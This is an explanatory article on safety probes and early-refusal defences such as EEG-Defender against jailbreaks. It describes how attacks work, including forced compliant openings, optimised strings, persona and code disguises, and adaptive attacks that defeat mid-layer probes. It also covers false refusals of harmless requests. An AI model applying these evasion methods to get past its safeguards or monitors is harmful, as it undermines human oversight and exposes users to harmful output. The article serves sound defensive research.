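# Intermediate-layer safety heads and early refusal as defences against perturbation attacks on language models

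## What are intermediate-layer safety heads, and what are they meant to stop?

An intermediate-layer safety head is a small classifier attached to the inside of a large language model. The model processes text in a series of steps, called layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers. The safety head uses the numbers from one or more layers to score how harmful a request or reply is. When the score is high, the surrounding software can refuse the request, cut off the reply or send the case to a slower, more careful check. Safety heads are unrelated to "attention heads", which are a standard part of the model.

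Developers build safety heads mainly to defend against jailbreaks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". A model that refuses a plainly worded harmful request will sometimes answer it once someone changes the wording or adds to it. A perturbation attack alters a request in this way, keeping its purpose but aiming to change the decision of the model or its safeguard.

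### How a prompt becomes a reply

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt "How do I bake bread?" is about six tokens, counting the question mark. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through its layers. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, two open models from Meta, each have 32 layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a second step then transforms each token's numbers separately. This produces a new list of the same length for each token, called the token's hidden state (or activation) at that layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden state holds 4,096 numbers. Six tokens and 32 layers therefore give 192 hidden states before the model writes its first word.

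Only one of those 192 feeds directly into the choice of the next word: the last layer's hidden state at the last token. The model multiplies it by a large matrix W, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(next token) = softmax(W·h₃₂)

The software picks a token from this next-word distribution, adds it to the text, and the process starts again.

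*FlowPrefill* (Hsieh, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases in how a model handles a request. In prefill, the model reads all the prompt's tokens in parallel and ends by producing the first token of the reply. In decode, it writes the rest of the reply one token at a time, and each new token goes through every layer. At the end of prefill, then, every layer has already produced hidden states for the whole request and the user has seen nothing. Chat software inserts a few marker tokens after the user's message to open the assistant's turn. The hidden states of those markers are especially useful because the model's own assessment of safety is easy to read from them, according to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025).

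### Why the refusal sits at the output end

Chat models learn to refuse from example replies and from training that rewards preferred answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with the base models they were built from, and found that most of the difference lay in the first few tokens of the reply. Given 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama 2 7B began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The base version gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the same instructions, but only 2.1% when its replies were forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Even a model without safety training tends to keep refusing once its reply begins with a refusal.

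Conversely, when a reply had begun to comply, the safety-trained models often continued complying, and the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the compliant opening grew longer. Qi and colleagues point to the training data, because people do not naturally write examples in which someone starts to help and then refuses.

That leaves the decision vulnerable. If a refusal depends on whether the reply begins with "I cannot" or with "Sure", an attacker may only need to change the relative probabilities of a few opening words, rather than everything the model has computed about the request.

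These figures come from small models of 2023 and 2024, and training has since changed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI replaced training on flat refusals in GPT-5 with training on the safety of the whole answer. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, usually do not open with a refusal, but the opening still matters in some of them. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, tracked a refusal-related signal inside reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The signal stayed fairly strong while the model read a harmful prompt, then dropped sharply at the first token the model wrote. Forcing the reasoning to start with the word "Safety" cut harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in the model built on Llama, and from 49.2% to 20.1% in one built on Qwen. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration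 of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, still cite the concentration of alignment in the opening tokens as a known weakness.

### Perturbation attacks

A harmless request shows the main kinds of change as well as a harmful one would.

| Kind of change | Example | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | How do I bake bread? | | |
| Misspelling | How do I baek braed? | The characters, and so the tokens | Word order and purpose |
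| Rewording | What are the steps for making a loaf at home? | Nearly every word | Purpose |
| Optimised string | How do I bake bread? (then a row of odd words and symbols) | Text added at the end | The whole original request |

A human reader would see that all of these ask for a bread recipe, but the model receives quite different inputs, because a misspelt word breaks into different tokens, which slightly changes every hidden state after it. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) rewrote 440 unsafe instructions in 20 ways, including misspellings, slang, questions and other languages, and tested more than 50 models on the rewritten versions. The models' compliance rates varied significantly with the form of the request.

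Unlike the others, the optimised string comes from a computer search, and no person would write it. The search usually selects the string by how much it raises the probability that the reply begins with an agreeable phrase, which directly exploits the weakness Qi and colleagues described.

Safeguards that read text are also sensitive to wording. A guard model is a separate language model that classifies prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models on ordinary paraphrases of replies, not attacks, and found that all six sometimes reversed their verdict even though the meaning hadn't changed. In their simplest example, the reply "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" got a safety score of 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" got 0.41, which counts as unsafe. More worryingly, half of the replies that the 8-billion-parameter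 Llama Guard 3 had confidently marked unsafe had at least one rewording that it marked safe.

### Where a safeguard can sit

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, sorts safeguards by whether they act before, during or after the model's processing. Those that act during processing can do so in two places, which makes four in all.

- On the input text, a filter or guard model checks the prompt before the main model starts. It can save the whole cost of an answer, but it has only the wording to go on.
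- On the inner layers, a safety head reads hidden states while the model works. This requires access to the model's internals, which the developer has and an outside customer of a commercial model normally does not.
- On the next-word distribution, software changes the probabilities of the coming words. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) concerns the first few tokens of a refusal, which steer the rest of the reply once they are in place.
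- On the output text, a filter or guard model checks what the main model has written. It can judge the actual answer, but by then the model has done the work, and a user who watches the reply appear may have read part of it.

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, argue that checking prompts or replies gives the defender no advantage, since the attacker sees the same text. Only the defender can see the hidden states of a closed commercial model. The advantage is smaller with an open model, because anyone can download it and inspect its layers.

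### The linear probe

The simplest safety head is a linear probe, which is a single formula:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is a hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length. w·h multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The constant b shifts the total, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts any total z into a score between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers run labelled harmful and harmless prompts through the model, store the hidden states, and adjust w and b until harmful prompts score near 1 and harmless ones near 0, leaving the language model unchanged. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses this form, on hidden states from the prefill phase, to detect hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads.

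Suppose hidden states had three numbers instead of 4,096, and training had produced w = (0.9, −0.5, 0.4) and b = −1. For a prompt with h = (2, −1, 0.5), the weighted sum plus b is 1.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 − 1 = 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82. For another prompt with h = (0.5, 1, 0.5), the result is −0.85, which gives a score of about 0.30. The probe flags only the first prompt if the threshold is 0.5, and passes both if it is 0.9.

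If someone misspells the first prompt and its hidden state moves to (1.6, −0.6, 0.5), the score falls to 0.72 and the probe still flags it. To get past the probe, a perturbation has to push the hidden state across the boundary where w·h + b = 0, and a change to the text may or may not do that.

Such a probe needs 4,097 learned parameters for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Khatri and colleagues replaced the single formula with a small neural network of 12.6 million parameters, which is still only 0.16% of the model's size. Running a probe also takes little extra computation because the model already computes the hidden states, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out. That work contributed to probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

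### Three things called "early"

The literature uses "early" for ideas that have little to do with each other.

A safety head on an inner layer produces a score early, but the model may well run through all 32 layers while the software decides what to do with that score. In an *early refusal*, the software stops the computation at, say, layer 12 and returns a standard refusal, so the remaining 20 layers never run for that request. EEG-Defender, a 2024 design, is the best-known example of early refusal.

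Early exit for speed lets a model answer from an inner layer when time or computing power is short, using a small output module that engineers add there. It has no safety purpose. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) examines 32-layer models that can answer after layer 15, 18 or 21. Such a model skips its later layers on both harmless and harmful requests.

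A safety check can also be early in time without being early in depth. Khatri and colleagues' classifier reads the final layer, but it can score a prompt before the model begins its reply.

### Measuring success and failure

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that end in a harmful answer. To succeed, an attack has to get past both the safeguard and the model's own refusal training. Wang and colleagues therefore also count how many attacks get past the safeguard, including those the model then refuses. If the safeguard lets through 30 of 100 attacks and the model refuses 12 of those, the safeguard has missed 30% of the attacks but the attack success rate is 18%.

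Researchers also have to decide what counts as a harmful answer. Xie and colleagues judge a reply by its content and ignore its tone, so a reply that opens with "I'm sorry" but then gives the help counts as compliance. Latif and colleagues score a reasoning model's visible working separately from its final answer, because the working can contain harmful material even when the answer is a refusal.

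A classifier also has a false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags. This rate can be high when harmless requests use alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and that a threshold set on one collection of prompts did not transfer to another.

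A false refusal occurs when the system as a whole declines a harmless request, which can happen even with no classifier attached. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) report that one of their safety-trained models declined to answer "How do I blow up a balloon?" The opening words also mattered. On one test set of harmless but alarming-sounding questions, a Llama model answered 39% when the refusal sentence came first in its training examples and 60% when it came last.

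A false positive doesn't have to cause a false refusal if classifiers are arranged in a cascade, where one that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, in which the first stage can tolerate many false alarms because a flag there leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

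### The hypothesis

The case for reading intermediate layers rests on the conjecture that an attack tuned to change a model's output may leave earlier signs of harm intact. The search for an optimised attack string scores candidates by how the reply begins, and this score doesn't reward removing signs of harm from, for example, layer 10. In *EEG-Defender*, Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024) describe the idea geometrically. The model's representations of jailbreak prompts lie close to those of openly harmful prompts in the early and middle layers, and drift towards those of harmless prompts only in the later layers.

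An attack may change a model's intermediate layers as well as its last one, since the last layer computes its result from the layers before it. Yang and colleagues trained a special token to keep the refusal signal strong at the start of the reply. In the Llama-based model, this reduced the rate of harmful answers to plain harmful requests to 2.2%, but the rate was still 25.3% when the attack used optimised strings. They suspect that jailbreaks often act before the reply begins, by altering the model's internal assessment of whether the request is harmful. If they are right, a safety head would be reading a signal that the attack has already changed.

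## Do a model's inner layers recognise harmful requests that it goes on to answer?

A model's inner layers often recognise harmful requests that it goes on to answer, in the limited sense that a small classifier can detect the harm from the model's hidden states. The evidence is strongest when something other than the request has weakened the refusal, such as a forced opening to the reply or further training of the model. The signal often weakens, and sometimes disappears, when an attacker rewrites the request itself.

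"Recognise" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. Harm is decodable if a classifier can separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's hidden states. The model uses that information if changing it changes what the model does. The information survives an attack if the classifier still works on the altered request.

Information can be decodable without playing any part in refusal. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell whether a request was longer than most others of its kind. The probe worked well, but there is no reason to think chat models refuse requests because they are long.

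### Harm is readable without safety training

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) made an early case that inner layers recognise harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues tested models from five families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon), with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. At every layer they trained two simple classifiers on the hidden state of the prompt's last token. One drew a straight boundary, as a linear probe does, and the other was a neural network with a single layer of 100 neurons. The harmful questions came from three public test collections, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. They sampled 500 prompts and kept 30% for testing.

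Before the first layer, the classifiers did little better than guessing, because the last token's vector contains no information about the words before it. After one layer their accuracy was close to 80%, and within a few layers it passed 95%. Base models gave about the same results as chat models. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn to tell harmful from harmless text during pretraining, and that safety training connects this ability to refusal.

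In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, a later comparison of 18 base models with their chat versions, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result. They found that safety training strengthened the push towards refusal but did not systematically make harm easier to read. To measure this push, they converted hidden states into next-word scores before and after each step inside a layer, and checked how far the step raised refusal words over compliant ones. They then compared the effect on harmful and harmless requests. In the second step of each layer, after attention, the extra push for harmful requests was larger in the chat model in all 18 pairs. It also shifted towards later layers, with the last quarter of the layers supplying a median of 23% of it in base models and 64% in chat models.

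So harm can be detected in early layers and the refusal forms in later ones, which means a safety head could work in the layers between. But the accuracies overstate how well the classifiers detect harm. In the 2024 experiment, AI models had written all the harmless questions, so a classifier could have scored well by recognising their style. Cao and colleagues found that their probes' scores depended heavily on the choice of data. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes reached at least 0.998 on requests from the same sources as the training data, but 0.83 to 0.96 on ordinary and harmful requests from new sources. When the harmless requests had alarming wording, the range was 0.67 to 0.93.

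### Does the signal peak in the middle?

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for a signal without training a classifier at all. They picked eight layers spread through each model and multiplied the hidden states there by the model's output matrix, the one that normally sees only the last layer. This trick, known as the logit lens, gives a rough next-word distribution for an inner layer. For every token in the prompt they then calculated the entropy of that distribution:

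H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of word v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. With only four possible words, entropy is 1.39 if all four are equally likely and 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each.

Average entropy did not reliably identify harmful prompts, but the way entropy changed along the prompt was a better indicator. In harmful prompts, entropy tended to fall from token to token in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and to rise in Gemma 7B. Nikolenko and colleagues scored each prompt by the share of steps in which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. About 69% of the way through the layers, this score had an AUC of 0.94 on Llama and Qwen3 and 0.76 on Gemma. The signal was strongest between roughly 50% and 85% of the depth and weaker at the last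 layer, where the AUC fell to 0.57 on Gemma but only from 0.941 to 0.929 on Qwen3.

That result is only weak evidence that inner layers keep what the output loses. Despite the paper's title, the harmful prompts were plain requests rather than jailbreaks, and nobody checked whether the models would have answered them. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions, without the safety training whose failure is in question. The most serious problem is that the AUC fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen3 and 0.44 on Gemma when the harmless prompts had a similar form to the harmful ones, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Nikolenko and colleagues accept that their score reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether its meaning is harmful.

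The mid-depth peak may also reflect the entropy measure more than harm itself. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses a "harm direction", a line in the space of hidden states that runs from typical harmless requests towards typical harmful ones. In samples of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, the average harmful prompt moved steadily further along that line from layer 8 to layer 32, with no decline at the end.

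### Harmful requests that the model answers

In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues, a different team from EEG-Defender's, studied plain harmful requests that chat models answered and harmless ones that they refused. They read the hidden states at the last token of the user's text and at the last of the marker tokens between that text and the reply.

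At the end of the user's text, the hidden states for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the last marker, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The hidden states seem to reflect the content of the request at the first position and the model's coming decision at the second.

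Cao and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. They trained eight chat models further on harmless material, such as general instructions, programming tasks and maths problems, to produce 138 new versions. Such training can weaken refusals even though nothing in the data is harmful, and one version of Ministral 8B answered 91.7% of harmful requests. The researchers had trained their probes on the original models and applied them to the new versions without adjustment.

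At the end of the user's text, the old probes worked as well as before. Their AUC never fell below 0.998, and they missed at most 3% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. At the last marker token, the same kind of probe missed a median of 39%. A retrained Llama 3.1 8B answered one request for tools that collect email addresses from websites. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, that request scored 0.90 at the end of the user's text and 0.01 at the last marker token.

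This qualifies the earlier finding from *Any-Depth Alignment* that marker tokens are an especially good place to read a model's assessment of a request. They may be a good place for a safety head, but only until someone retrains the model. The result at the better position also depends on familiar data. On requests from new sources, the probes kept a median of 84% of their original separation in the versions with weakened refusals.

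### When the opening of the reply is forced

The cleanest demonstration comes from *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), which changed neither the request nor the model. It began each reply to harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test collection, with a short agreeable phrase and had the model continue from there. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the refusal rate fell from 1.00 to 0.03. A linear probe at the prompt's last token gave the answered requests an average score of 0.975, against 0.966 for refused ones. Because the model refused almost nothing after the forced opening, the refused group consists of harmful requests that it had declined under normal conditions.

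| Model | Refusal rate, normal | Refusal rate, forced opening | Probe score, harmful requests answered | Probe score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.907 | 0.122 |

Kwon counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which could misclassify an evasive or garbled reply as an answer. In a check of 50 replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48 weren't refusals and 45 of those contained harmful material, which suggests that this problem made little difference. The attack was weaker on larger models but still worked. Refusals fell from 98% to 24% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 100% to 15% on a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3.

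Part of this result was guaranteed by the models' design. Each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the state at "bread" in "How do I bake bread?" is the same whether the reply begins with "Sure" or with "I cannot". A forced opening comes after the prompt, so it cannot change anything that a prompt-side probe reads. Kwon says this, and notes that a text filter on the prompt is equally immune. The experiment does show that the signal was strong in the first place, so a failure to recognise the harm was not why the models answered.

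The result can't carry over to attacks on the prompt, which do change the hidden states that the probe reads.

The probe was also not a general detector of harm. Its average score was 0.97 on AdvBench requests but only 0.49 on the unsafe questions in XSTest, which pairs unsafe questions with harmless ones that sound alarming. It wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless ones. When Kwon added harmful prompts from a second source to the training data, the average score on unsafe XSTest questions rose to 0.89, but the false positive rate rose to 64%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.78, because the extra data raised the scores of unsafe and harmless questions alike without separating them any better.

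### Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe can only show that a model's hidden states contain information. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change those states and see what happens to the reply.

Zhao and colleagues asked chat models whether a given request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. When they shifted the hidden states of harmless requests along the harm direction, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting them along the refusal direction, taken from the last marker token, generally left the answer at "No". In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

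In the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" here is not a true refusal, which would mean declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction is named for its effect, which is mostly to trigger words of refusal. It is still unclear whether the direction represents declining to help in general. The evidence on harm is stronger, because the same shift changed the models' stated judgement of a request.

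Kwon asked whether the harm signal affects refusal. With a weaker forced opening, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 harmful requests and answered 29. The strength of the harm signal predicted which requests the model refused, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, but request length and the number of alarming words did not. With only 70 requests this is moderate evidence, but it suggests that the signal influences refusal unless the forced opening is strong enough to override it.

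Intervention experiments gave similar results. Under the full attack, adding the harm direction to the hidden states of the reply restored refusals in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. In a separate test of position, adding it to the first half of the reply restored refusals in 42% of cases, compared with 6% for the second half. When Kwon added the direction to the prompt as well, the model also refused 40% of harmless requests, so this is not a very precise way to control refusals.

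Replacing the whole hidden state at the start of the reply with the average from harmful prompts brought refusals back to 100%, but so did replacing it with the average from harmless prompts. Any large disruption at that point broke the forced continuation, and the model fell back on refusing. The result is therefore very weak evidence that the model recognises harmful requests.

Kwon's test on a base model helps explain why a model can answer a request despite a strong internal harm signal. Cutting the attention from the early part of the reply to the forced opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while cutting an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. A base model has no safety training for an attack to suppress, so the forced opening seems to work mainly because language models continue whatever text they have started. This also fits Qi and colleagues' earlier finding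 that a forced apology makes even base models refuse.

A probe in the middle layers may be detecting an approaching refusal, whatever the reason for it, which is a further complication for safety heads there. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. A set might ask for the phone number of a made-up person, which the model can't know, and that of a real private individual, which it shouldn't give, along with an answerable version of each question.

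In all six models the researchers tested, moving from the answerable question to the refused one shifted the hidden states in much the same direction, whether the model refused for safety or for lack of knowledge. The two directions matched most closely between 25% and 50% of the way through the layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. Features specific to either kind of refusal emerged mainly in the upper layers. The researchers call this pattern "commit-then-specify" because the model first moves towards refusing and the grounds become distinct later.

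The overlap was uneven. A probe trained on safety refusals correctly classified 80% to 86% of knowledge cases, while one trained on knowledge refusals did so for only 58% to 63% of safety cases. Son and colleagues kept only questions that all six models refused or answered as intended, so their results cannot show what happens in the middle layers when a model answers a harmful request. The results are still a reason to test any mid-layer probe on questions that a model declines for reasons other than harm.

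### When the attack changes the prompt

Zhou and colleagues also trained their classifiers to sort prompts into three groups: harmless, plainly harmful and jailbreak. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. On the chat version of Llama 2 7B, the linear classifier was right 85% of the time after one layer and 99% after six. On a Mistral model, it started at 39% and reached at least 99% by the sixth layer. They took this as a sign that jailbreaks don't deceive the early layers.

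The test does not fully support the conclusion. The classifier was trained on jailbreaks as a separate class, so it could have learned to recognise them by their strange strings or elaborate framing rather than by their harmfulness. Detecting disguised harmful requests is harder for a safety head trained only on plain ones.

Their account of what goes wrong later in the model is better supported. Using the logit lens, they found that chat models' middle layers, roughly 16 to 24 of 32, favoured words with a negative tone for harmful requests and a positive tone for harmless ones. Base models did not show this pattern, and jailbreaks made it less clear. Replacing a single hidden state at layer 23 with one from a harmless request raised the share of harmful requests that Vicuna 7B answered from 11% to 79%. For Llama 2 7B, the share rose only from 0% to 2%, so the link between harm and refusal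 was much easier to break in some models than in others.

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes that read the hidden state at the prompt's last token and were trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. When jailbreak text surrounded the harmful requests, detection fell from 95% to 72% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 95% to 87% on Mistral 7B and from 95% to 64% on OLMo 3 7B. Larger probes did not reliably improve detection.

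When Doda could locate the original request inside a jailbreak that the probe had missed, the same probe always flagged the request at that position. The signal had faded by the last token. Taking the highest score from anywhere in the prompt would catch all these jailbreaks, but it also flagged every harmless question in XSTest. A statistical model of how the hidden states change across the prompt recovered 90% to 95% of the missed jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless XSTest questions.

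Attacks differ in how much they weaken a model's harm and refusal signals. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the two signals separately near the end of Llama 3.1 8B, for jailbreaks that had worked. Asking the model to play a persona left the harm signal in place and weakened the refusal signal. Rewording the request had the opposite effect. Disguising it as computer code weakened both, so that the prompts looked much like harmless ones on both measures. Weng and colleagues found that optimised strings left the push towards refusal close to normal and succeeded less often, while the most successful attack had the weakest harm signal.

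These results partly support Yang and colleagues' suspicion that jailbreaks often act before the reply begins. Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal returned while the model was writing its harmful reply, strongly for persona and reworded prompts and more weakly for prompts disguised as code. A safety head that also monitors the reply could therefore catch some attacks that one limited to the prompt would miss.

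Most of these attacks were designed to get an answer from the model, not to evade a probe. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that a mid-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 produced by an adaptive attack, which takes the safeguards into account.

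## How can a model refuse before its last layer?

A model can refuse before its last layer if the software running it scores the prompt while the layers process it, and stops once the score is high enough. EEG-Defender compares the prompt's hidden state at each layer with the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts. It counts the layers where the harmful average is closer and refuses when the count passes a threshold. In its first tests, it stopped most jailbreaks and caused few extra refusals of ordinary requests. The evidence that early layers are the best to read is much weaker, because the choice of data put the later layers at a disadvantage.

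### From prompts to prototypes

EEG stands for "early exit generation". Zhao, Dou and Huang started from ToxicChat, a public collection of messages people typed into an online demo of Vicuna, an open chat model. Its training set has 5,082 prompts, 384 of them harmful. They gave the harmful prompts to the model they wanted to protect and kept only those it refused, identifying refusals by searching the replies for stock refusal phrases. That left 302 prompts for Llama 2 7B and 140 for Vicuna 7B.

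They then ran the refused prompts and the harmless ones through the model and stored the hidden state at every layer, at the last position before the reply. At each layer they averaged the hidden states of each group, which gave two "prototypes" per layer:

g(k, i) = (1/Nₖ) Σ hᵢ(x)

Here i is the layer, k is 1 for refused harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, and the sum runs over the Nₖ prompts x in group k.

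To classify a new prompt at layer i, the software measures the cosine distance from its hidden state to each prototype:

d(h, g) = 1 − (h·g) / (‖h‖ ‖g‖)

‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. The distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. The layer's vote, cᵢ, is 1 if the harmful prototype is closer and 0 if the harmless one is.

Each of these classifiers is a linear probe. If u₁ and u₀ are the harmful and harmless prototypes scaled to length 1, the harmful one is closer exactly when h·(u₁ − u₀) is above 0. This is the earlier probe formula with w = u₁ − u₀ and b = 0. The weights come from two averages rather than from training. Zhao and colleagues chose this method because they had so few refused prompts.

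### Counting the votes

EEG-Defender adds up the votes from the first 75% of the layers, which is 24 layers in a 32-layer model, and compares the total with a threshold t:

refuse if c₁ + c₂ + … + c₂₄ > t

The researchers set t to 12 for Vicuna and 11 for Llama 2.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the harmful prototype at layer 10 was (1, 3) and the harmless one (3, 1). A prompt with the hidden state (2, 3) is at a cosine distance of 0.04 from the harmful prototype and 0.21 from the harmless one, so layer 10 adds a harmful vote. Suppose every other layer up to layer 14, except layer 3, also adds one. With a threshold of 12, the thirteenth harmful vote triggers the refusal at layer 14. The software then returns a standard sentence without running layers 15 to 32.

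A prompt with a harmful vote at every layer would stop at layer 13, the earliest possible exit. The latest is layer 24. "Early" therefore means between about 40% and 75% of the way through the model. (The paper's formula requires the score to exceed the threshold, but its text says the model stops when the score "reaches" it. On the second reading, refusal takes one vote fewer.)

Zhao and colleagues also give scores for real prompts. On Vicuna, a request for a bot that spreads disinformation, with an optimised string attached, scored 20. A request for a bot that spreads "inspiration and news", with the same string, scored 7, and EEG-Defender let it through while two rival defences refused it. On Llama 2, a harmful question placed among innocent writing tasks scored 19, while a harmless question in the same position scored 10, just below the threshold of 11. There are only two pairs, but they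 suggest that the votes depend on what the prompt asks for as well as its odd format.

The researchers must have let all 24 layers vote in these examples, because a system that stopped at the thirteenth harmful vote could not record a score of 20. With early stopping, the system would have refused a prompt with 20 harmful votes by layer 17 at the latest, since at most four harmless votes could have come before the thirteenth harmful one.

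Twenty-four layers' votes provide less evidence than twenty-four independent votes would, because each layer builds on the output of the one before, so neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes. Counting votes also ignores how close each one was. In the example above, a layer with distances of 0.04 and 0.21 counts the same as one with distances of 0.20 and 0.21.

### How well it worked

For the main test, Zhao and colleagues took 50 harmful questions from AdvBench and turned them into 750 jailbreak prompts with ten published attacks. They compared EEG-Defender with five other defences:

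- a perplexity filter, which blocks text that another language model finds improbable
- in-context demonstration, which adds examples of refusals to the prompt
- self-reminder, which adds instructions to behave responsibly
- RA-LLM, which checks whether the model still answers when random parts of the prompt are missing
- SafeDecoding, which raises the probability of words that begin a refusal.

| Defence | Attack success, Vicuna | Attack success, Llama 2 | Harmless requests answered, Vicuna | Harmless requests answered, Llama 2 |
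|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 27.1% | 95.67% | 94.33% |
| Perplexity filter | 79.3% | 20.5% | 86.00% | 76.67% |
| In-context demonstration | 62.8% | 3.4% | 95.00% | 48.33% |
| Self-reminder | 59.1% | 8.5% | 95.67% | 60.00% |
| RA-LLM | 26.3% | 21.8% | 74.33% | 92.33% |
| SafeDecoding | 9.5% | 20.0% | 77.33% | 92.33% |
| EEG-Defender | 8.4% | 5.7% | 89.00% | 92.33% |

The paper's headline figure is a reduction of about 85% in attack success. This is the mean of the relative reductions on two models, 90.4% on Vicuna (from 87.3% to 8.4%) and 79.0% on Llama 2 (from 27.1% to 5.7%). The mean weights the models equally, although far fewer attacks worked on Llama 2 to begin with.

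EEG-Defender's main advantage was that it did well on both models. SafeDecoding was almost as good at stopping attacks on Vicuna but refused many more harmless requests. In-context demonstration stopped more attacks on Llama 2, but the model then answered fewer than half of the harmless requests. With EEG-Defender, Vicuna refused 20 more of the 300 harmless requests than it did without a defence, and Llama 2 refused six more. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a public collection, so they barely test how the defences handle harmless questions that sound alarming.

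Results varied a lot between attacks. Five of the ten attacks never succeeded on Vicuna with the defence on. The success rate of optimised strings, the attack that best fits the theory behind inner-layer safety heads, fell from 88% to 19% on Vicuna and from 13% to 0% on Llama 2. The defence did worst against an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. It still succeeded 30% of the time on Vicuna and 40% on Llama 2. On Llama 2, this attack and a closely related one accounted for every remaining success.

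The researchers tested a third model, Guanaco 7B, with jailbreaks they had made for Vicuna. Attack success fell from 67.7% to 10.0%, and the share of harmless requests answered fell from 90.00% to 83.33%. They also swapped the prototypes of the two main models. Attack success rose only from 5.7% to 8.1% on Llama 2 with Vicuna's prototypes, but from 8.4% to 20.3% on Vicuna with Llama 2's. Vicuna is a retrained version of Llama 2, so even closely related models may need their own prototypes.

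Used only as a detector, EEG-Defender flagged 96.1% of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat's test set, but only 61.2% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. Its combined score was still higher than those of seven other detectors, including GPT-4 and Llama Guard. However, the comparison favoured EEG-Defender because its prototypes came from ToxicChat's training set.

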